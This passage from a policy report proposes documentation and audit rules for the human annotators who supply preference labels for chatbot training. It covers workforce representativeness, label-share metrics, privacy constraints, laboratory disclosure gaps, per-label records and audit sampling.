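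Some studies have found that information about annotators does help predict their ratings. In *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), demographics reduced the average error in predicting individual ratings from 0.88 to 0.79, and adding survey answers reduced it to 0.69. *iNews* (2025) measured how strongly people felt about news posts. The content alone explained 13.1% of the variation, and adding a broad set of personal characteristics raised this to 28.6%. But *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which observable attributes explained only a limited part of the variation between annotators.

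The composition of a workforce can change which response a reward model favours, even when differences between annotators have only small effects on individual labels. Suppose 55% of women and 45% of men prefer response A to response B. Gender then explains 1% of the variation in labels, and guessing each label from the annotator's gender would be right 55% of the time instead of 50%. But a reward model would best fit labels from a workforce of women by scoring A 0.20 higher than B, and labels from a workforce of men by doing the reverse.

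Treating a group's average as a fact about each member is called the ecological fallacy, which gives *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) its title. One woman on a panel can't represent the views of women in general. In Ali and colleagues' data, agreement about toxicity was equally low among women and among men, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38 in each group.

Most of this research concerns offensive language, and none of it measures how much demographics explain people's choices in ordinary chatbot comparisons. Zhang and colleagues' survey of 15,000 people comes closest. It asked participants to choose between chatbot responses that expressed different values, such as religious tradition or individual autonomy. Preferences varied widely within each of the five countries, so nationality alone would be a poor guide to a person's preferences.

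### Headcounts and label shares

A headcount gives every annotator equal importance, but some people label far more than others. A common measure of this is the effective number of annotators:

effective number = (n₁ + n₂ + …)² / (n₁² + n₂² + …)

Each n is the number of labels from one person. If 40 people give 250 labels each, the effective number is 40. If five of the 40 instead give 60% of the 10,000 labels, or 1,200 each, and the other 35 share the rest equally, with about 114 each, the sum of the squares is about 7.66 million. Dividing 100 million by that gives an effective number of about 13, which means the dataset is as concentrated as if 13 people had shared the work equally.

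A group's share of the labels can also differ widely from its share of the workforce. If 20 of the 40 annotators are women but the five busiest are all men, women supply only 23% of the labels. A company could then truthfully report a balanced workforce while training on data that comes mostly from men.

Contributions to real projects can be this uneven. At one point in Anthropic's early work, about 20 people had supplied 80% of the data, so the effective number of annotators was at most about 31, however many others took part. *Hotter and Colder* (2025), a dataset of labelled Icelandic blog comments, had 170 annotators, who gave a mean of 113.7 labels each but a median of 27.5. The less active half therefore gave at most about 12% of the labels. In Community Alignment, the median of 67 comparisons per annotator is close to the mean of about 65, so there is no sign of this imbalance.

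The same formula works for countries. HelpSteer3-Preference's general tasks had annotators in 22 countries, but the effective number of countries is about 2.7 because so many were in the United States.

Weighting can correct a group's share of the influence but can't add annotators to the group. Suppose a group makes up 20% of the population but only two of 40 equally active annotators. Raising its weight to 20% gives each of the two a tenth of the total influence and lowers the effective number of annotators from 40 to about 27. If one of the two has an unusual dislike of long answers, the model will learn it as though a tenth of the population shared it.

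Maurer and colleagues point out that individual comparisons can be unrepresentative even when the annotator pool matches the population. If a group makes up 10% of the annotators and three people judge each comparison, 73% of comparisons will have nobody from that group. With ten annotators per comparison, 35% still will.

Uneven allocation can also create false patterns. In one of Maurer and colleagues' datasets, texts with many misspellings, slang words or non-Latin characters happened to go to more Hindu annotators, who tended to rate them as not hateful. A model could wrongly learn that such text is harmless. For texts with slurs against women, Maurer and colleagues suggest collecting labels from many women of different backgrounds, which makes better use of a budget than collecting more labels for every text.

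### Obstacles to asking and publishing

OpenAI wrote that legal constraints prevented it from hiring contractors by demographic criteria. US law generally forbids employers to choose workers by race, sex or religion, and many other countries have similar rules. Academic researchers often use quotas to recruit people for paid studies, as the PRISM team did, but a vendor hiring for months of work is more likely to be subject to these rules.

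Zhang and colleagues built a balanced subset from a larger pool, which may avoid some of the difficulty because it involves selecting data rather than deciding who gets a job. But the subset left out 39% of their annotators, so a company that trained only on such a subset would pay for many labels it didn't use. Lawyers would still have to check the method in each country.

Privacy law limits which questions a company may ask. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection to data on ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation, though not to age or gender. Companies usually need explicit consent to collect such data, and consent is not freely given if annotators fear losing work by refusing. The survey must therefore be voluntary, so some annotators may not reply, as happened with InstructGPT.

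A few ordinary attributes can identify someone. Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographic details mainly helped their model with annotators who had a unique combination of age, gender, race and education, because the combination identified them individually. Six age bands, three genders, five ethnic groups and four levels of education make 360 combinations, more than three for each person in DICES-350. In a team of 40, colleagues would probably recognise the one Zimbabwean in InstructGPT's table. Hiding a small group's figure doesn't always help, since a reader who knows the total can subtract all the other groups to find it.

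Annotators may also give false answers. If a project is open only to certain countries, or pays more in some of them, people have a reason to misstate where they live. Maurer and colleagues had to remove annotator codes that came with conflicting personal details, because several people might have shared one account. Checking passports would catch some of this, but it would be very intrusive for a survey about religion or politics, and it couldn't verify answers about either.

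Demographic categories from one country often don't fit people in another. InstructGPT's table has rows for Southeast Asian and East Asian annotators but none for South Asians. It lists ten of 19 respondents as Southeast Asian, but the only Southeast Asian nationality listed is Filipino, with four respondents. The Bangladeshi respondents probably chose the nearest available label. Kirk and colleagues let participants describe their ethnicity and religion in their own words, then sorted the answers into groups by hand. This respects how people see themselves, but the sorting involves judgement, so the organiser should publish the sorting rules.

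### Does a representative pool make a model's behaviour legitimate?

Representation has a political appeal that goes beyond accuracy. The argument from representation to legitimacy runs roughly as follows:

1. Some questions about how a chatbot should behave have no answer that all reasonable people accept.
2. A random or representative group can settle such questions for the population it comes from.
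3. A company that trains on the group's labels follows the group's decisions.
4. The chatbot's behaviour on those questions is therefore legitimate.

Coyne supports the second step by citing philosophers who favour choosing political representatives by lot. But annotators are people who have an account on a platform and accept its pay rates. Using quotas to match their ages and genders to the census does not make them a random sample. Even with ideal random sampling, the margin of error is about six percentage points for 300 people and about 18 for a subgroup of 30. The chatbot may also have users in countries that were not represented on the panel.

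The third step is weaker still, because annotators can choose only between the responses they see. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models on everyday prompts and found that only about 15% of sets of four responses from the same model included one that favoured traditional values. If a grieving user asks for help and all the responses are secular, even a panel of religious annotators can't express a preference for a spiritual answer.

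When the researchers instead asked a model to write four responses with diverse values, the share rose to 60%. They also had an AI judge choose the responses that favoured a given value, and trained models on those choices. Fine-tuning on ordinary responses barely changed the models' behaviour, even when the responses came from 21 different models. With the more varied responses, the tuned models beat the originals in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. A representative panel therefore has little influence if the company gives it only similar responses to choose from.

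Under majority rule, a religious minority that makes up 10% of a perfectly representative panel could lose every vote on prompts about its own faith. Coyne notes that people accept losing a vote more readily if they have other chances to be in the majority. Giving the minority more weight or a veto might be fair, but it would need a justification other than the panel's resemblance to the population.

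The argument does show that, on questions reasonable people dispute, the views of a matched sample are a better guide to public opinion than those of a few designers, and that a company that binds itself to those views gives up some arbitrary power. Panels would have more control if they wrote the rules, as in Collective Constitutional AI, a method Coyne describes in which a representative body chooses principles and an AI model applies them. A company that only collected labels could fairly claim that a sample matched to Brazil's adults on age and gender preferred a certain response, but not that Brazilians had approved its chatbot.

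### Clauses on the workforce

The standard could require the organisation to:

- name the target population before recruitment, with the attributes it will match, or state that there is none;
- report annotators' countries and working languages for each type of task;
- collect other personal attributes only through a voluntary survey, and publish the questions and the response rate;
- report each group's share of the labels as well as its headcount, and the effective number of annotators;
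- publish any weights it gives to groups, its reasons for them and the unweighted results;
- merge groups of fewer than ten people before publication, and check that nobody can recover them by subtraction.

Many companies would state that they have no target population, which is perfectly acceptable when annotators apply a policy.

Country and language are always worth reporting because they affect whether annotators understand the prompts, and vendors already need them to assign work. For small teams, however, the requirement to group small categories takes priority. OpenAI would have had to group InstructGPT's annotators by region, since no nationality in its table had more than four people.

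OpenAI's anonymous survey also couldn't have met the clause on label shares, because nobody could connect the answers to the labels. The platform or another third party could store the answers under the annotators' codes and give the company only group totals. Annotators who decline to answer should appear as a separate group. If 30% of annotators decline and they supply half the labels, a table that leaves them out describes only half the data.

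The standard shouldn't set quotas for any group, because the right composition depends on the purpose and hiring by quota may be illegal. But if a company says its labels represent a population, an auditor can compare each group's share of the labels with that population's official statistics.

Feedback from users needs separate treatment, because companies don't recruit the people who press the thumbs-up button. Törnberg and colleagues cite an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. Companies rarely have reliable information on their users' politics and probably shouldn't collect it for this purpose. They can still report how many labels came from users, but shouldn't count those labels when assessing whether their annotators match any population.

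## What records an auditor would need

Checking most of the rules proposed so far requires records that laboratories rarely publish. An auditor can't recompute hourly pay without time logs, or rerun a filter without the raw labels. Laboratories have also published less information about recent models than about early ones.

### What laboratories disclose

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveys the public documents for six model families from five companies: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Chalkidis asked ten questions about each family. Six covered what the objectives were, who chose them, which one takes priority when they conflict, how the annotation was designed, how annotators were hired and prepared, and how prompts were chosen. The other four covered how the labels were filtered, how many there were, how they were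 used and whether they were published.

Fourteen of the 60 answers are missing entirely, including six for Gemma and five for Qwen. Chalkidis found nothing on how Google hired or prepared annotators for Gemma, or how Alibaba did so for Qwen.

This count makes the companies look more open than they are, because one old paper can provide the answers for a whole model family. Almost everything known about OpenAI's annotators comes from the 2022 InstructGPT paper. Among the newest releases in the survey, Claude 4 came with a general statement about the platforms that manage Anthropic's data workers, and Llama 4's model card mentioned human data from vendors. Chalkidis found no details of how annotators were hired or trained for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Gemma 3 or Qwen 3.

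Secrecy may not be the only reason companies publish little about how they collect feedback. Chalkidis suggests that they now write mainly about reasoning and other new abilities, that their collection methods may have changed little, and that AI feedback has replaced much of the human work. Outsiders can't tell which explanation applies, because a company that has stopped using annotators publishes the same thing as one that uses them but doesn't mention them.

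*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Three of these concern data that people create or annotate for training: its main sources, the instructions, and the workers' pay, location and protections. Of the 12 indicators about acquiring data, which include these three, IBM met all 12, Google four, Anthropic three and OpenAI one.

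Anthropic scored zero on all three indicators about human data. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, one of the score sheets behind the index, quotes the company as saying that it uses internal teams and "a variety of third party data generation vendors", and that further details are proprietary. The instructions that Anthropic published in 2022 earned no point because the researchers couldn't tell whether annotators still used them. Anthropic did disclose a contract that requires vendors to "comply with the minimum expectations" for crowdworkers' well-being, but only to "consider implementing best practices". It gave no pay figures.

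In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the test had also become harder, since 55 of the indicators were new and the researchers had tightened others. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% to 30% over the same period, which is a better sign of declining openness.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a form, intended as a "common minimal baseline", for the summaries that the EU's AI Act requires. When Anthropic completed the form for Claude Opus 5, it named its web crawler and described the kinds of model that produced its synthetic data, but the form had no field for the people who supplied preferences. Open Future's *AIA transparency template blueprint v.2.0* (2024) had proposed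 asking about annotation methods, the criteria for recruiting crowdworkers, the task they received and the checks on reliability.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, explain that the summaries should help people exercise their rights, especially in copyright and data protection. That is probably why the form concentrates on where data came from. Compliance is uneven. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries, many vague or incomplete, and 46 models for which the researchers found no summary.

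### Documentation templates

*Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) is the best known of several templates for describing a dataset. It includes questions about who collected the data, what they earned, and whether the creators kept the raw data. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, by Bender and Friedman, proposed a template for language data that includes the age, gender, ethnicity and first language of annotators. It also covers the people who wrote the guidelines, whom most disclosures leave out. The current version, in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements* (McMillan-Major and Bender, 2024), still has a section on annotators' demographics.

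*CrowdWorkSheets* is the closest of the three to preference data. Its questions cover the subjective parts of the task, the choice of annotators, the platform and pay, disagreement, and the release of the data. A company that answered them fully would disclose far more than any recent system card does.

There is little evidence that people use datasheets. Papers cite them more than 2,000 times, according to *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025), but a citation doesn't mean that anyone filled one in. A datasheet has over fifty questions, and *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports completing datasheets for three popular datasets, then switching to a much shorter format for the rest because the full one took too many resources.

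These templates also describe a dataset as a whole. A company could truthfully write that annotators followed version 8 of the guidelines and earned $18 an hour on average, but nobody could connect either statement to a particular label. *Datasheets for Datasets* rules out using datasheets to verify a dataset's composition or track its versions. An auditor therefore needs a separate record for each label.

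### The record for one label

Suppose a user asks how long chicken soup keeps in the fridge. The response on the left gives three to four days in a single line. The one on the right gives a week, which is too long, but adds useful advice on cooling and storing the soup. The table shows a minimum record for one invented label on this comparison.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Label and comparison | Label 20417, comparison 8812 |
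| Annotator and work session | K-173, session 5520 |
| Guidelines | Version 7 |
| Question format | Format 3: two responses, six-point scale, "unsure" allowed |
| Order | Newer model's response on the right |
| Time | 12 March, opened 10:04:10, submitted 10:07:30 |
| Payment | $1.00 credited on 12 March, deducted on 15 March |
| AI assistance | None |
| Raw label | Right response slightly better |
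| Later changes | 14 March, reviewer R-09: left response much better. Reason: "error" |

The annotator spent 200 seconds, which comes to $1.00 at $18 an hour, so the original payment was correct. An auditor can see from the guidelines that version 7 put helpfulness first and that version 8, which put accuracy first on questions of food safety, took effect on 13 March. K-173 answered before that date and followed the rules then in force, but the reviewer applied a rule introduced later.

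The company may have good reason to update old labels, but it should record the reason as "new guidelines". By calling the change an error, it docked K-173 a dollar and lowered their accuracy score, even though they had done the work properly. K-173 could lose the job after enough such entries. The training file contains only the final preference for the left response, so an auditor couldn't learn any of this from it.

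The session number links the label to time spent outside individual comparisons, such as training and waiting. Without it, an auditor could confirm the dollar payment but couldn't calculate effective hourly pay.

Storage is hardly an obstacle, since 50,000 labels at a kilobyte per record take up about 50 megabytes. Joining the parts of each record is harder, because the laboratory, the vendor and the platform may each hold some of them. All three need to use the same number for each label. They could also publish a daily hash of the records, as proposed for the guidelines.

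### Three ways to audit

Reading documents is the cheapest method. It shows whether a rule exists and whether the company's texts contradict each other, but not whether anyone follows the rule. Readers also make mistakes. In the transparency index, two researchers independently assigned each of the 1,300 scores and disagreed on 138, or about one in ten. The average score rose by almost ten points after the companies saw their results and responded. An audit should therefore use two readers and let the company respond before reaching a verdict.

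Wan and colleagues also tested an AI agent on documents from six companies. On average, it found more information than the researchers had on 13 of the 100 indicators and less on eight. But for each company, it found more on at most one of the indicators about data, computing and other inputs. The researchers suggest that finding such information requires close reading of a few documents, while agents do better when facts are scattered over many pages. Some of what the agent found was irrelevant, so a person had to check its findings.

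An auditor can inspect systems and logs to see what happened on the platform. The auditor can submit a test label and check the entry it produces, much as China's standard has assessors do with platform logs. Opening a live task to see which guidelines it displays would show whether Anthropic's published instructions are still in use. The auditor can also compare totals. If the vendor paid for 52,000 judgements but the dataset and its removal log together contain 50,000, the other 2,000 need an explanation.

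Logs don't record what happens off the platform, such as a supervisor telling annotators by phone to work faster. Auditors can uncover this through interviews, and they can relabel a sample to check whether the recorded judgements follow the guidelines. Both methods are slow and expensive, so auditors would use them on small samples.

### How many labels to check

Some faults have a clear definition, such as a label without a guideline version. Suppose 5% of all labels have this fault. The chance that one randomly drawn label is free of it is 0.95, so for n labels:

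P(no faults found) = 0.95ⁿ

An auditor who checks 59 randomly sampled labels and finds no faults can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below 5%. If the rate were 5% or more, a sample of that size would have no faults at most 4.85% of the time (0.95^59 = 0.0485). Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 labels with no faults. These sample sizes are nearly the same for a dataset of 50,000 labels as for one of five million.

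But a test that allows no faults will often fail a fairly good vendor. If 2% of the vendor's labels are faulty, a sample of 59 has only a 30% chance of containing no faults. The auditor can instead draw a larger sample and allow a few faults, keeping the same 95% confidence that the fault rate is below 5%.

| Faults allowed | Labels to check | Chance of passing with a true fault rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|
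| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% |

The auditor has to choose a row before drawing the sample. Otherwise a vendor that fails on a sample of 59 labels could ask for another 34, and then another 31, until it passes.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor draws the labels from a complete list. If the vendor picks them, or has already deleted the bad ones, 59 clean labels prove nothing. The result applies only to the dataset as a whole. A vendor that supplied 4% of the labels would contribute about two of the 59, so the auditor needs a separate sample to assess that vendor.

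### Relabelling works better for rules than for taste

When annotators apply a company's policy, someone else who knows the policy can check their work by relabelling some of the comparisons. If the annotators and the checker are each right 95% of the time, independently, they will agree on about 90% of comparisons. If the annotators had clicked at random, agreement would be about 50%, and 30 relabelled comparisons would normally be enough to tell the difference.

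If the labels express taste and 60% of people prefer one response in each comparison, two honest people will agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), compared with 50% for random clicking. The auditor would have to relabel nearly 4,000 comparisons to have a good chance of telling honest labels from random ones. A single mismatch would not show that the original label was wrong, because neither person's taste is more correct than the other's.

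When annotators judge by taste, an auditor can learn more from totals than from individual choices. A new group recruited in the same way should favour the shorter response about as often as the original group did, even if individuals choose differently. The auditor can also examine the process, for example by checking that annotators saw the declared question and that nobody removed them for giving unpopular answers.

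Anyone relabelling under a policy should use the version of the guidelines in force when the item was first labelled, and shouldn't see the original label. Someone should then settle each mismatch between the two labels by citing a rule. In the soup example, a relabeller using version 8 would have repeated the reviewer's mistake.

### Vendors and trade secrets

A laboratory may hire a vendor that hires a smaller vendor, which finds annotators on another company's platform. Each company can truthfully reply that someone else has the records. The transparency index partly allows this, since it gives a company the point on data workers for disclosing that it doesn't know their conditions. That is reasonable for an index of openness, but a standard should treat the same reply as a missing record.

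The laboratory could solve much of this by contractually requiring each vendor to keep the minimum record, give the auditor access and impose both duties on any subcontractor. The auditor could test the chain by tracing a few labels, each back to a payment. A small vendor may find keeping these records burdensome, so the laboratory or platform should provide the software.

Companies have some secrets to protect. Their prompts may reveal upcoming products, and their borderline examples may help people evade the rules. But a competitor would learn little from the share of labels that changed after review. IBM met every indicator on the inputs to its model, so disclosure is possible. However, IBM sells mainly to businesses and may have more to gain from disclosure than OpenAI does.

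Confidential access suits the sensitive material. The auditor reads prompts and guidelines on the company's machines, takes no copies, and publishes the method, the sample sizes, the faults and the verdict. The public then has to trust the auditor, though a second auditor could reduce the need for that trust by occasionally repeating part of the work.

### Annotators who fear for their jobs

Records that protect annotators can also reveal who they are. A code such as K-173 hides a name, but the times, country and written reasons may be enough for a colleague to recognise the person. Under EU law, coded data also remains personal data while someone can link it back to a name. The platform should therefore store the list of names separately and delete it once the periods for appeals and audits have passed, though it can keep the labels.

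Interviews carry a greater risk for annotators. A vendor can send an annotator who complains less work instead of dismissing them, which leaves no decision to appeal. A confidentiality clause may also make annotators afraid to speak.

Several protections would help:

- The auditor chooses people at random from the full list, including some who have left, and contacts them without going through the vendor.
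- The contract states that confidentiality doesn't apply to conversations with the auditor.
- The auditor pays for the interview, so that it doesn't appear in the vendor's payroll.
- The published findings describe only problems that several people reported or that a record confirms.
- A few months later, the auditor checks the logs to see whether the people interviewed received less work than similar colleagues.

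None of this works well on a team of five, because a manager can guess who talked to the auditor. On a team that small, the auditor could interview everyone or rely on records.

### Who chooses the auditor

A company that selects and pays its auditor can replace a strict one with a lenient one, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient even if nobody asks. A certification scheme could assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from fees collected from all companies. A weaker option is to let companies choose but require them to change auditors every few years and publish the reason for any early change.

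Academic auditors have conflicts of interest too. In October 2025, Kevin Klyman, who co-wrote the transparency index, took a role at Google, a company the index scores. Wan and colleagues disclosed the move and stated that the scores were already final, that Klyman took no further part, and that a colleague had reviewed Klyman's contributions. A standard could require the same disclosures from any auditor who moves to a company they have assessed.

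### Complying on paper

Even if a company keeps every required record, some may be inaccurate. The platform might record version 8 of the instructions for each label while annotators work from a saved copy of version 7. The field for AI assistance might default to "none", so that 50,000 labels are marked "none" without any annotator having answered the question.

Disclosure laws face a similar problem. California's AB 2013 requires AI companies to describe their training data. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, argues that Anthropic and its peers don't seem to take the law seriously, because Anthropic's disclosure looked entirely chatbot-written. The evidence is mostly stylistic, and AI-written text can be accurate, but readers can't check this disclosure's accuracy because they have no records to compare it with.

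The best protection against inaccurate records is to test a rule with more than one kind of evidence. If every label records version 8 of the guidelines, the auditor can ask a few annotators which version they have open. The auditor should look more closely at any field that always contains the same answer, and the platform shouldn't fill it in automatically. The auditor can also wait until labelling is finished to choose which rules to examine in depth, so that the vendor can't prepare for just those.

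### The proposed clauses

The table combines the clauses from the earlier sections with those on records and audits. "Disclosure only" means the organisation must publish the information but doesn't have to reach a particular value. It suits figures that a vendor could easily inflate, such as agreement between annotators. The living wage is only a recommendation because of the objection to letting a standards committee set wages.

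| Rule | Evidence | Audit method | Suitable as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare whose judgement the labels express, for each dimension | Dated declaration | Compare with the question and the first label's date | Requirement |
| Define the criteria, the tasks to skip and the tools allowed | Guidelines | Read | Requirement |
| Rank the criteria and give borderline examples, if labels apply a policy | Guidelines | Check that the examples follow the ranking | Requirement |
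| Log changes to the guidelines and answers that interpret them | Archive, hashes and messages | Compare versions, sample messages | Requirement |
| Publish the definitions, ranking, skipped tasks and dates of changes | Public page | Compare with the full guidelines | Disclosure only |
| Test annotators before they use a new version, with reviewed gold answers | Test results, authors and grounds of gold answers | Compare test dates with first labels | Requirement |
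| Keep the question as shown, and randomise the order of responses | Stored formats and positions | Open a live task, count positions | Requirement |
| Repeat 2% of comparisons, and at least 300 | Repeated labels | Recompute the match rate | Requirement, with disclosure only for the rate |
| Report pass marks, attempts allowed, pass rates and removals | Test and removal records | Recompute a sample | Disclosure only |
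| Have a person decide on suspensions and removals, with reasons and an appeal | Dated decisions | Sample decisions, interview | Requirement |
| State which AI tools annotators may use, and record the help with each label | Rules and label records | Inspect logs, interview | Requirement |
| Report median and tenth-percentile effective hourly pay by country | Payroll and time logs | Recompute, interview | Disclosure only |
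| Pay for required time and good-faith work, with allowances based on measured times | Payroll and time logs | Match sessions with payments | Requirement |
| Pay at least a local living wage | Payroll and source of the figure | Look for pay below it | Recommendation |
| Warn of disturbing material, and let annotators skip it without loss | Warnings and skipped items | Check later pay and ratings, interview | Requirement |
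| Collect three independent labels on 2% of comparisons, and at least 300 | Raw labels | Check the random draw | Requirement |
| Keep all raw labels and the grounds for adjudication | Label records | Rerun the filters, compare totals | Requirement |
| Report agreement and removals at each filter | Counts and statistics | Recompute | Disclosure only |
| Name the target population, or state that there is none | Dated statement | Compare label shares with official statistics | Requirement |
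| Report countries, languages, label shares, effective number of annotators and any weights | Vendor records and survey | Recount | Disclosure only |
| Keep surveys of other personal attributes voluntary, and merge small groups | Survey and published tables | Try to recover small groups by subtraction | Requirement |
| Keep the minimum record for every label | Platform logs, payroll and change history | Draw at least 59 labels | Requirement |
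| Bind all vendors to the same records, auditor access and protected interviews | Contracts | Trace labels back to payments | Requirement |
| Publish who chose and paid the auditor | Audit contract | Read | Disclosure only |
| Change auditors every few years | Past audit contracts | Read | Recommendation |
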